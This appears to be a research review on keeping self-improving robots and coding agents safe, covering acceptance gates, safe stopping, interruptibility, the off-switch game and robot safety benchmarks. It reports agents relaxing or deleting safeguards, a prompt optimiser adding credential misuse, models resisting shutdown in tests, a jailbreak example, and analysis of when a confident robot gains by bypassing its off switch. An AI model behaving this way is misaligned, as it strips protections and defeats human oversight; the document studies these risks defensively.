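The 120 extra runs kept every loop from ending unprotected under the model it was developed with. But in five of the six loops, one more deletion would then have been enough to cause harm. The weaker model ignored some of the remaining safeguards, much as the worn sensor disabled the second check on the drawer. With two stronger models, the lost safeguards made little difference.

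The significance test has the best results in this table, but it worked because deleting a safeguard in AppWorld gained the agent almost nothing. In the second environment, a simulated clean-up of server files, the agent had a tight limit on steps, and the safeguards used them up. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. The significance test failed to preserve protection in 7 of 12 loops there, because deleting safeguards produced real gains.

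More testing made this worse. When So and colleagues had one safeguard lower task success by 15 percentage points, all six agents kept it with gates that used 20-task batches, and all six lost it with gates that used 40-task batches. A larger batch can confirm a smaller gain in task success, so the gate also approves removing safeguards that lower success by less. Adding more ordinary trials to an unsafe robot's gate could cause the same problem.

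Most of the deletions in the experiments were planted, so the results don't show how often such losses happen in practice. In the 18 loops where a model wrote its own edits freely, it rarely deleted a safeguard outright, but seven of the ten accepted edits to the safety text relaxed a check.

### How much carries over to robots

The faults in both studies come from how a system chooses between versions, which doesn't depend on whether the agent manages files or controls a robot arm. Coding agents for robots also keep editable notes and stored programs. For instance, RAX's agent wrote overlapping rules about arm postures and about keeping clear of the cameras. If a later edit dropped one of these rules to save time, it might not cause a collision for weeks.

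The failure rate in these tests does not predict how often robots would fail this way, because it varied with the model and the task. All 22 lasting failures in the 48 histories came from programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, while on another permission task Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the model that had the problem.

Robots can lose a safeguard in ways that software agents can't. Sensors wear out and cameras get knocked out of place. Luo and colleagues describe a less visible case, which arises because many robot policies output numbers on a standard scale and other software converts these into movements using statistics from the training data. If an update changes the statistics, the same number produces a different movement. For example, if 0.5 used to mean 10 cm per second and now means 20, an unedited safety limit of 0.5 may now let the arm move twice as fast.

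Luo and colleagues list testing safeguards over several generations of a self-revising physical robot as an open problem, and Zhou and colleagues found only limited evidence on it. Conclusions about robots that store what they learn in code therefore depend on the software results and reasoning from them. There is more direct evidence about robots that store it in model weights.

### Further training of robot policies

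Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, tested how further training on only harmless tasks affects vision-language-action models, the networks that turn images and instructions into movements. Each harmless task had a dangerous twin that needed nearly the same movements, such as handing a baby a knife instead of a toy. In simulation, all four models tested got better at the dangerous twins as they got better at the harmless tasks.

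They then trained one model, π0, for a real Franka arm, with a mannequin for the baby and harmless stand-ins for the hazards. The figures are percentages of completed attempts, with 100 trials per instruction.

| Task family | Harmless version | Dangerous version | Dangerous version, after training with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89 | 82 | 0 |
| Inserting a utensil, dangerously into a power outlet | 33 | 25 | 1 |
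| Throwing away a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 0 |
| Mixing liquids, dangerously two cleaners | 29 | 17 | 1 |
| Throwing things away, dangerously valuables | 42 | 41 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 0.4 |

The early versions completed few dangerous tasks because they completed few tasks of any kind, so it would be a stretch to call this a loss of safe behaviour. But the practical result is the same for an owner watching only for accidents, who would have seen a safe robot become dangerous as it practised ordinary chores.

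The last column shows that training can reduce the problem. Half of that version's training examples paired a dangerous instruction with the arm starting to approach and then returning to its resting position. Average success on the harmless versions didn't fall (it was 47.4%). In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly on twins that looked or sounded alike. Chen and colleagues trained the refusals and the chores in the same round, so the experiment doesn't show whether the refusals would survive the next round.

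Work on language models gives some reason to doubt that safeguards survive repeated self-improvement. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites findings that harmless further training can compromise a model's safety, and that the damage is greater when task training comes after safety training than when it comes before. A robot that learns tasks after it is sold is also trained in that more damaging order.

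Simulated robots have also lost safe behaviour they had already learned. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained an arm on a series of jobs, all with the same rule that it must not tip over a coffee mug. With one standard method for safe learning, violations jumped when the job switched from turning a faucet to pressing a button, and again when the button job came up a second time.

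Methods that preserve a robot's old skills didn't reliably keep it safe. On a simulated running robot that lost and regained its legs, elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, reduced speed-limit violations by 13%, well within the variation between runs. When the researchers also subtracted a penalty from the robot's reward each time it broke the limit, violations fell by 95% compared with ordinary training, and the reward fell by about a fifth. On the arm, this combination avoided the jumps in violations but completed only 14% of its jobs, compared with 85% for the standard method. A robot that rarely finishes a job has fewer chances to knock over a mug, so part of that safety may come from the same clumsiness that made the early π0 look harmless.

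### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to keep safeguards where the learning system can't edit them, as RAX's developers did with its motion limits. In So and colleagues' server clean-up, freezing only the instruction to ask an owner before deleting kept all six agents protected, but lowered success on ordinary tasks by 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' fixed guard blocked every unauthorised action as it happened, but 35 of the 288 programs it guarded failed to do all their permitted work, because blocking a program's actions doesn't repair the program.

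Freezing also requires knowing which parts matter for safety. When So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing tool that rewrites an agent's instructions, three times, it kept every credential rule word for word. But in two of the three results, it added an instruction elsewhere to log in with the stored credentials. With the weaker model, these two agents misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs. A frozen safeguard also goes out of date as the robot and the room change, so a person has to keep revising it.

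A second remedy is to test each safeguard separately, either by switching the others off or by switching off one at a time and checking that the rest still work. The third gate in the AppWorld table used the one-at-a-time method. It kept every agent protected in the server clean-up too, but it lowered ordinary success by 35 percentage points because it kept three safeguards that reduced it when one might have been enough. It also checked only whether a safeguard was needed, and in all three loops with free editing it let a model weaken the wording of one.

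The main difficulty with testing on a robot is the time it takes. Running thirty trials for each of four safeguards means 120 trials per proposed change, which take six hours at three minutes each. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Nobody should run these trials with a real hand in the drawer, so they need a dummy hand or a simulator, but a simulator may miscalculate the contact forces that the second check depends on.

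The remaining option is to repeat the full set of tests, either after every change or at intervals. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, full testing from the start left all 288 programs correct after 12 rounds, compared with 193 under a looser routine. But the fully tested programs cost only 43% less to run than the originals, while the loosely tested ones cost 61% less. If each version did only one batch of work, the tests cost more than the improved programs saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was 63% of the original.

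A robot can't repeat 30,000 physical trials every night, and Zhou and colleagues add that full retesting can itself cause harm. Short tests for one hazard are more practical. Suppose both checks on the drawer fail at a random moment, the robot finds a hand in a drawer once a week, and a test with a dummy hand takes ten minutes.

| Time between tests | Average time unprotected | Average number of times fingers get caught | Testing time per month |
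|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 2.1 | 10 minutes |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 0.5 | 43 minutes |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.07 | 5 hours |

Periodic tests should compare the robot with both last week's version and the version a person first approved. If each change can lower the success rate by half a percentage point and still pass, 40 accepted changes could lower it by 20 points. Some tests should also be new each time. Zhou and colleagues warn that test results are no longer independent evidence once they influence which changes a system proposes or keeps.

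To save time, engineers can repeat only the tests that a change affects. Luo and colleagues suggest recording which versions of each component a test covered, and marking its result as stale when any of them changes. This would catch the altered speed scale if somebody had listed the conversion statistics as something the speed limit depends on. It would miss the worn force sensor and the second kitchen door, because they don't appear in any record of software versions. Some tests therefore have to run on a fixed schedule, even when nothing seems to have changed.

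## Will a learning robot let people stop and correct it?

If no version of a robot's program passes its safety tests, somebody has to stop the robot, and this can go wrong in three ways. A walking robot may fall on someone as it stops. A robot that learns from rewards may start to avoid useful work because people interrupt it when it does that work. A robot that plans ahead may get better results by keeping people away from its off switch. Hadfield-Menell's *The Off Switch* lists an agent that acts to prevent its own shutdown as an "extraordinary" engineering challenge. It lists a machine that is simply hard or expensive to turn off as an "ordinary" one, which engineers haven't finished solving for walking robots.

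### Cutting the power makes a humanoid fall

When an operator cuts the power to a factory arm, the arm brakes or coasts to a stop. A humanoid on two legs stays up only because its software keeps correcting its balance, so it falls if it loses power while walking. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap", because the usual safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe.

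The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*. They warn that a robot that collapses could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. If a robot of that height $L$ toppled like a rigid, uniform pole, its top would hit the ground at

$$v=\sqrt{3gL}=\sqrt{3\times9.81\times1.63}\approx6.9\text{ m/s}$$

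which is nearly seven times the speed of the arm in the earlier braking example. A real robot's joints fold as it falls, so its head would probably land more slowly.

A safe stop has to end with the robot standing, and its motors and balancing software have to keep working afterwards. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Braking too hard can topple it.

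Ding and colleagues built such a stop for a Unitree G1 humanoid working in an area of 3 by 1.5 m. When somebody crosses a light curtain along the open side, a safety computer sends the robot a wireless command to halt. Detecting the person and delivering the command takes about a tenth of a second. The robot then needs 0.3 to 1 second to come to rest, so the whole stop takes about 1.1 seconds at worst. The standard for placing light curtains uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. At that speed, somebody could get almost 1.8 m into the area before the robot stopped, which is more than the 1.5 m length of its shorter side.

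The halt worked in all 12 trials in which the researchers broke the communication link, but 12 successes rule out only failure rates above 22%. Industrial safety engineers expect much stronger evidence. In a comparable Siemens emergency stop, the pair of switches that cut the power is rated at about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. No such figure exists for the software that keeps the G1 balanced.

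### Some moments are too late for a safe stop

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict from the robot's current state whether a stop would succeed. To get examples, they copied states from a G1's work at a conveyor into a simulator, triggered the stop there, and recorded whether the robot ended up standing without falling or hitting anything. In most of the failures, the robot stayed upright with its feet in place, but its upper body struck something on the way to the standard stopping posture, because the stop controller doesn't take the surroundings into account.

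On five new runs of the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the states in which a stop would fail, and 70.0% of those in which it would succeed. In simulation, a stricter setting caught 99.4% of the bad states but also flagged 38% of the good ones. Sun and colleagues argue that detection above 99% satisfies the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety level. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that study, more cautiously write that a monitor learned from data can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself supply the evidence that certification needs. Their caution seems right, because when Sun and colleagues gave the simulated floor more grip, the robot tripped in ways that were new to the network, and the share of bad states it recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

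Engineers may also have to retrain such a monitor when the robot's job changes, which is a serious drawback if the robot keeps learning new jobs. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, avoid this by training one stop controller for each type of robot without giving it any information about the task. They started a simulated G1 in 179,650 states taken from recordings of human movement that the controller had not trained on, and the robot came to a stable stand in 96.4% of cases. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s but dropped between 2 and 3 m/s. A learned program that makes the robot run faster can therefore leave it unable to stop safely, even if the stop controller is unchanged.

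If a stop looks unlikely to work, Long and colleagues' system switches the motors to a damping mode, which resists movement as the robot goes down. It tries to keep the robot upright only if two separate estimates have both been favourable for five readings in a row, at 50 readings a second. The table shows the results for 16,161 simulated stops.

| | Standing stop would succeed | Standing stop would fail |
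|---|---|---|
| System tries to stay upright | 13,873 | 31 |
| System switches to damping | 1,491 | 766 |

The rule avoided 766 of the 797 failed stops, but it also damped the robot in 1,491 cases where stopping would have worked. If the robot always falls when damped, it falls 2,288 times under the rule, compared with 797 if it always tries to stay up. The rule is then worthwhile only if a damped fall does less than about a third of the harm of a failed stop ($766/2{,}257\approx34\%$).

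Nobody has shown that a learning robot will let people stop and correct it. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned way of falling that reduced peak contact force by 68% in simulation. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that padding reduced the median impact pressure in real falls by 42%. Both results concern damage to the robot, not injuries to anyone it falls on.

Long and colleagues also triggered stops on a real G1 near the riskiest moment of several movements. On three of the easier movements, the robot failed to stop safely in one to three of 30 attempts. On the hardest, it failed in 28 of 30. The system's danger estimate had ranked that movement riskiest in advance, so a filter could use the same estimate to keep the robot out of risky states.

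### Interruptions can distort what a robot learns

A robot that stops safely every time may still learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. These interruptions lower the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its reward isn't defined in terms of the shutdown button.

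Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, and not as part of the task. Let $\pi$ be the robot's ordinary policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the policy that takes over during an interruption, such as "stand still". After a history $h$ of observations and actions, the robot picks action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

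Here $I(h)$ is 1 if somebody has pressed the button and 0 if not (it can also take values in between), and $\theta_t$ is the probability that a press takes effect, which has to rise to 1 over time. The policy is safely interruptible if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\big]=0$$

The history $h_t$ includes all past interruptions. $V^{\pi}$ is the future reward the robot's policy would earn from that point if nobody interrupted it again, and $V^{*}$ is the most any policy could earn. However often people have interrupted the robot, it eventually chooses as well as if they would never interrupt it again.

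Whether a learning method has this property can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward $r$ and the estimated value of what comes next, discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

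Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state $s'$, even if an interruption prevented the robot from taking it. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, even if it was forced. Orseau and Armstrong fix this in Safe-Sarsa by replacing that action with one drawn from the robot's own policy, as if nobody had interrupted.

The table applies the three methods to the warehouse, with no discounting and one box per job.

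| Method | Value used for the step outside | Learned value of going out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1, for carrying the box | 1 | Go out |
| Sarsa | 1 half the time, 0 when forced to stop | 0.5 | Sort boxes for 0.6 |
| Safe-Sarsa | 1, for the action its own policy picks | 1 | Go out |

This works only if the robot's log shows that it was standing still because of an interruption. If the log instead shows that the robot tried to carry a box and got no reward, Q-learning will also arrive at 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If a person steps in whenever the robot is about to drop a tray, for example, deleting those runs leaves only the ones in which the tray looked secure.

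The proof for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a robot that keeps trying every action in every state. If people always stop the robot at the same spot, it can't try everything there. The proof therefore allows some presses of the stop button to fail. In one version, the chance that a press works is $\theta=1-c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to that state and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c=1$, the robot would have a one in ten chance of ignoring a press on its hundredth visit, and a one in a hundred chance on its ten-thousandth. A smaller $c$ makes the robot less likely to ignore a press, but $c$ can't be zero.

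An emergency stop button should work every time, even if the robot then never learns the best behaviour in places where people always stop it.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised learner that can cope with any computable, deterministic environment. But they leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Many robots learn this way, and Long and colleagues used such a method to train their stop controller. Coding agents differ even more from the learners the proof covers. An agent that reads "trip outside failed" in its notes might write a program that stays indoors, just as Sarsa would learn to stay indoors.

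The approach also assumes that the robot's reward is already correct, so an interruption contains no information about the task. This is reasonable when someone stops the robot because of rain, but wrong when they stop it from handing a knife to a baby, because the robot should learn from that interruption that the action was bad.

### The off-switch game

Researchers call a system that accepts shutdown and correction "corrigible". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) start from the old worry that a machine maximising a fixed objective has a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective while it is off. They ask whether a robot would leave its off switch alone if its objective were to benefit a person but it were unsure what would do so.

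In the game, the robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three options:

- **Act** and bypass the switch. This is worth $E[U]$, the average value of the action.
- **Defer**, by proposing the action and leaving the switch working. The person then allows the action or turns the robot off.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.

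A person with perfect judgement allows the action when $U$ is positive and turns the robot off when it is negative. Deferring is then worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, the same is true of the averages:

$$E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max\big(E[U],\,0\big)$$

The robot therefore never loses by leaving the switch alone, and it gains if the action could be either good or bad.

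Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth $+10$ to a person with probability 0.6 and $-10$ otherwise. If the robot acts, the expected value is $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$. If it lets the person decide, the expected value is $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$, because the person stops the action if it is bad. A robot that maximizes expected value for the person will keep its off switch, since the switch adds 4.

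A robot that starts work without asking is still deferring to people in the sense that matters here if someone is watching, ready to press a working off switch that the robot hasn't bypassed.

### Growing confidence weakens the reason to defer

People make mistakes, though. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, and suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever kind of action it is. Then

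$$\text{Act: } 10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$$

$$\text{Defer: } 10p(1-e)-10(1-p)e=10(p-e)$$

Deferring is better than acting only if the robot's chance of being wrong about the action, $1-p$, is greater than the person's chance of making a mistake with the switch, $e$. In that case, the robot should leave the switch working.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a person who errs 5% of the time |
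|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

In the last row, the person would prevent a few bad actions but block more good ones, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch. This is awkward for a robot that keeps learning, because learning is supposed to make it more confident. If the robot estimates its failure rate as it did in the earlier drawer example, 19 successes in a row are enough to bring the estimate below 5%.

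When a bad action does more harm, the robot needs more successes in a row before it does better by bypassing the same person. If the penalty for a bad action is 1,000 instead of 10, it needs about 1,900. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day could reach that number in a morning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result for a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

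$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi_H'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, its slope $\pi_H'$ measures how closely the person's decisions follow the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, $\sigma^2$ shrinks towards zero and takes the first term with it. The second term remains as long as the person sometimes overrules the robot by mistake.

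Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. If the robot's 99% confidence is accurate and the person errs 5% of the time, bypassing the switch gives the person an expected payoff of 9.8 instead of 9.4, but bypassing it is dangerous if the robot's confidence isn't justified.

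### When the robot's model of people is wrong

Suppose the robot calculates that an action is good with probability 0.99, but the true probability is 0.6. It values acting at 9.8 and deferring at 9.4, so it acts. The real values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for deferring, so the person loses 3.5 on average each time. The mathematics of the game is still correct, but it guarantees only that the robot does what is best according to its own estimates.

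This could happen with RAX's drawer program without any unusual error. Because the program's estimated failure rate is 1.9%, a robot would bypass a person who errs 5% of the time. Suppose the cabinet had moved and every attempt failed. With the values used above, the robot would lose 10 on each attempt by acting on its own, but an average of 0.5 by deferring, because the person would stop 95% of the attempts.

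The robot can also misjudge how often the person errs. If it is 95% sure of an action and assumes that the person errs 10% of the time, it will bypass the switch, because acting has an expected value of 9 and deferring only 8.5. If the person errs only 1% of the time, deferring would have been worth 9.4, more than acting.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a version of the problem in which the person communicates a preference and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate what the person values. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is still uncertain about those values. This is a practical reason to avoid models that produce a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty.

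Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot permanently uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty defers reliably but is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of efficiency grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and a robot that writes its own programs has many. They can only recommend that the robot's uncertainty match the evidence, which is hard to ensure when its surroundings keep changing.

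"The Off-Switch Game" also notes a limitation of its model, in which the robot can learn only from the person's decision about the switch. A robot that can learn in other ways might disable the switch, gather information, and only then decide whether the action is a good idea.

### Do today's robots calculate any of this?

The game describes a robot that always picks the option with the highest expected value. RAX's air-fryer program fits circles to depth images and moves an arm. It has no estimate of what anybody values and no function that involves the off switch, so the game doesn't predict whether the program would allow or resist being switched off.

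The theorem may not apply to the language model that wrote the program. Developers train such models partly with rewards, but this doesn't establish that a model compares the expected value of its options in the way the game requires. Still, language models have resisted shutdown in some tests, so designers shouldn't assume that a system will let people stop it just because nobody gave it a reason to refuse.

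A robot can also lose its stop function without having any reason to resist being stopped. A coding agent trying to make a program faster might delete a line that checks for a stop signal, and the change would pass an acceptance test that measures only speed and success.

On a tabletop arm, engineers can make most of these questions irrelevant. RAX's operator can disarm the robot through software that the agent can't edit, so the stop works whatever the agent calculates. On a humanoid, the stop also needs working balance software, which gives a learning program more to interfere with. In Ding and colleagues' test area, the program that receives the stop command runs on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, alongside the balance software.

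The receiver, the stop controller and the balancing software it depends on should therefore run on a separate computer that the learning software can't write to. Operators would also need to test the stop, with nobody nearby, after any update that changes how fast the robot moves or what it carries.

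## Should the robot be taught values as well as fenced in?

A stop button protects people only if somebody recognises the danger in time. Suppose a robot tidying a living room puts a grandmother's pill case on a low shelf. The arm moves slowly and touches nobody, so a runtime filter doesn't stop it and a person watching sees no reason to. An hour later, a toddler opens the case. Such accidents happen without robots too. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an earlier robot model, reproduces a real injury report about a three-year-old boy who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

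As with the scalding bath, an engineer can write a rule against this danger only after somebody has thought of it. The case for teaching a robot values is that a robot that has learned what people want to protect could recognise such dangers without a separate rule for each. Van Lier and colleagues see the appeal of this approach, which redirects a robot's autonomy without reducing it, but argue it can't be enough.

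### From a written constitution to a benchmark

In January 2024, Google DeepMind presented AutoRT, a system that ran up to 20 robots at once in office buildings. One model described the view from each robot's camera, and a language model proposed tasks. The system checked the tasks against a written "robot constitution" and dropped any that broke a rule. The first rule came from Asimov's first law, and others excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances.

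These rules also excluded a lot of useful work, such as chopping vegetables, because the robot couldn't touch anything sharp. Besides the rules, AutoRT stopped the arms if the force on their joints passed a threshold, and a supervisor with an off switch kept every working robot in sight.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses real-world data to write constitutions, or sets of rules, for robots and then amends the rules to make them less crude. For example, "never hand anyone a sharp object" would stop a robot from passing a knife to a cook, so an amendment might allow it if the cook asks and the robot offers the handle first. The paper also introduces a test called ASIMOV, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions and was built from images of real scenes and hospital injury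 reports.

With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time, which was better than with no constitution or with rules that people had written. The model was still wrong in about one case in six, which is far too often for a robot that has nothing else to stop it.

### Testing a model that controls a robot

Later versions of the test are closer to what a robot does at work. ASIMOV-2.0, released with Gemini Robotics 1.5, added generated videos of safe scenes becoming unsafe, as well as questions about physical limits. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* also describes training models to reason in writing about the limits of the particular robot they control. A person can then read that reasoning to see whether a model refused to lift a pot because it was too heavy for the gripper or for an irrelevant reason.

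Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. It tests a planning model that controls a robot by calling tools, including a vision-language-action model that produces the movements. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that it covers:

- refusing tasks that break an operating limit
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
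- keeping the movement model away from tasks that are impossible or unlike its training
- asking a person for help when the instruction or the scene is unclear

The last ability could have prevented the accident with the pill case, if the robot had asked where medicine goes.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planning model that Google DeepMind released the same day. The model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. It did better than its predecessor and other companies' leading models on tests of following safety instructions and detecting people.

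Its timing is less precise. When Hansen and Xu asked it to find a particular moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. With a kettle that pours 50 ml a second, that error would overfill or underfill the cup by about 50 ml. This may be acceptable for coffee, but timing this imprecise is a poor basis for stopping a moving arm.

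### What the November 2026 scores measure

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new vision-language-action model on 10 November. Google DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open test of whether people can trick a robot into doing something unsafe. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the test has several hundred prompts in dozens of settings, and each prompt disguises a dangerous request as an ordinary one. One such prompt might ask a robot to "season the soup" from a bottle of drain cleaner.

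Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of such attacks, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. 凤凰网 treats these figures as scores on the new test. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) says the company reported them separately and didn't identify the 99.5% as an ASIMOV-Jailbreak score. Either way, the 99.5% is for Argon, a general-purpose model, and doesn't measure how safely Gemini Robotics 2.5 moves an arm.

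The failure rate fell from 18% with ER 2 to 0.5% with Argon, which is a large improvement. But an attacker can try more than once. If each new wording had an independent chance of working at these rates, an attacker would need to try 139 wordings to have a better than even chance of getting one past Argon, compared with four for ER 2.

Most accidents at home don't involve an attacker. Planted instructions didn't fool Argon in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but it kept moving a knife above a basket with a hand in it, even though nobody had disguised that request. Resisting tricks and noticing ordinary danger are different abilities, so a robot that is excellent at the first could still put pills where a child can reach them.

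The other prominent figure from November is a 96% success rate at picking car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories, where a planning model tracked the work and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled a humanoid's arms and hands. The rate measures whether the parts ended up in the right containers. 凤凰网 notes that the company didn't disclose the number of trials.

### A good score can go out of date

Learning makes benchmark scores out of date, as it does other test results. Suppose a robot misjudges 0.5% of the situations in a benchmark, and then learns to use the oven. If 2% of its work now involves hot dishes, and it misjudges 30% of those situations, its overall error rate becomes

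$$0.98\times0.5\%+0.02\times30\%\approx1.1\%$$

The error rate has doubled, but the robot would still score 99.5% if an engineer repeated the old benchmark, because that benchmark includes no hot dishes. Engineers therefore have to expand the test as the robot's skill library grows.

Learning can also make a planner's good judgement less useful. A robot that learns in code stores a program under a name such as "tidy the living room". The planner may judge correctly that tidying is harmless and call the program without checking which shelf it uses. When a robot learns in weights, its movement model can acquire dangerous abilities from harmless practice. In *HazardArena*, training on ordinary chores also taught robots to hand a knife to a baby. A planner's answers to questions about babies and knives don't show whether the movement model would carry out an order to do this.

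A benchmark is still useful as part of an acceptance gate, because a lower score after an update is a good reason to keep the old version.

### Steering what the robot sets out to learn

Values could also influence what a robot chooses to practise. An open-ended learner that follows novelty might keep balancing knives because it has a lot to learn about them. PILLAR Robots, the European research project behind van Lier and colleagues' paper, tries to give such learners a purpose.

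In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), Gianluca Baldassarre and colleagues define a purpose as what designers or users want from the robot. The robot uses its own representation of that purpose, which they call a "desire", to direct its exploration. It then turns the desire into concrete goals for the room it is in, so "keep the kitchen tidy" might become "get these plates into that rack". The robot can make mistakes when its desire doesn't match the person's purpose, or when the goal it picks doesn't fit the desire.

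In a simplified version of this kind of steering, a robot estimates how much it would learn from each practice goal, multiplies this by the goal's relevance to tidying the kitchen, and picks the goal with the highest result. The numbers here are invented.

| Practice goal | Expected learning | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a knife on its point | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Stack plates | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
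| Open the locked cupboard under the sink | 7 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The purpose stops the robot from practising with knives, but the robot now practises opening the cupboard where the family keeps its cleaning products, because that is relevant to tidying. A family with a toddler wouldn't want this. A purpose makes learning more useful, but safer only if somebody has included safety in the purpose.

### Four obstacles to complete alignment

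In "Acceptable Misalignment" (October 2026), van Lier and colleagues argue that no method can align a robot completely with human values. The first of the two approaches they consider is to build a robot that is a genuine moral agent and chooses to do right. This might require something like artificial consciousness, and an agent that made its own moral choices might not share its owner's values.

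The other approach is to teach or encode a set of values, as a robot constitution attempts to do. The table lists four obstacles to this, drawing on earlier work by Iason Gabriel and by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Its examples concern a care-home resident with diabetes who asks a robot for cake.

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Not everybody can take part in choosing the values, so somebody has to choose for others | The resident, her doctor and her daughter would each write a different rule |
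| A short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts | "Respect her wishes" conflicts with "protect her health" |
| Values change over time | The home may later decide that residents should take more of their own risks |
| Engineers may fail to convey all the background assumptions and exceptions | If her blood sugar is dangerously low, she needs sugar quickly |

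They also reject the assumption that a more closely aligned robot is always more acceptable. A robot that makes the right choice 99.9% of the time might make its remaining mistakes with medicine, while one that makes the wrong choice more often might only put cups in the wrong cupboard.

The obstacles mean a robot's judgement can't be perfect, but that alone is a weak reason to stop improving it. They also matter more for some decisions than for others. Almost everyone agrees that a toddler shouldn't have somebody else's pills, so the main obstacle to handling dangers like this is technical, and better models and tests can reduce it. But even a much better model couldn't settle what the robot should do about the cake, because the people involved disagree about the right answer.

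### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

Since some incidents will happen, van Lier and colleagues ask when people should tolerate the risk. They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall, so the builders limit the height of the equipment, put soft ground under it and remove sharp edges. The potential harm that remains after all such measures is called the residual risk, a term also used in European law. Van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions for accepting it.

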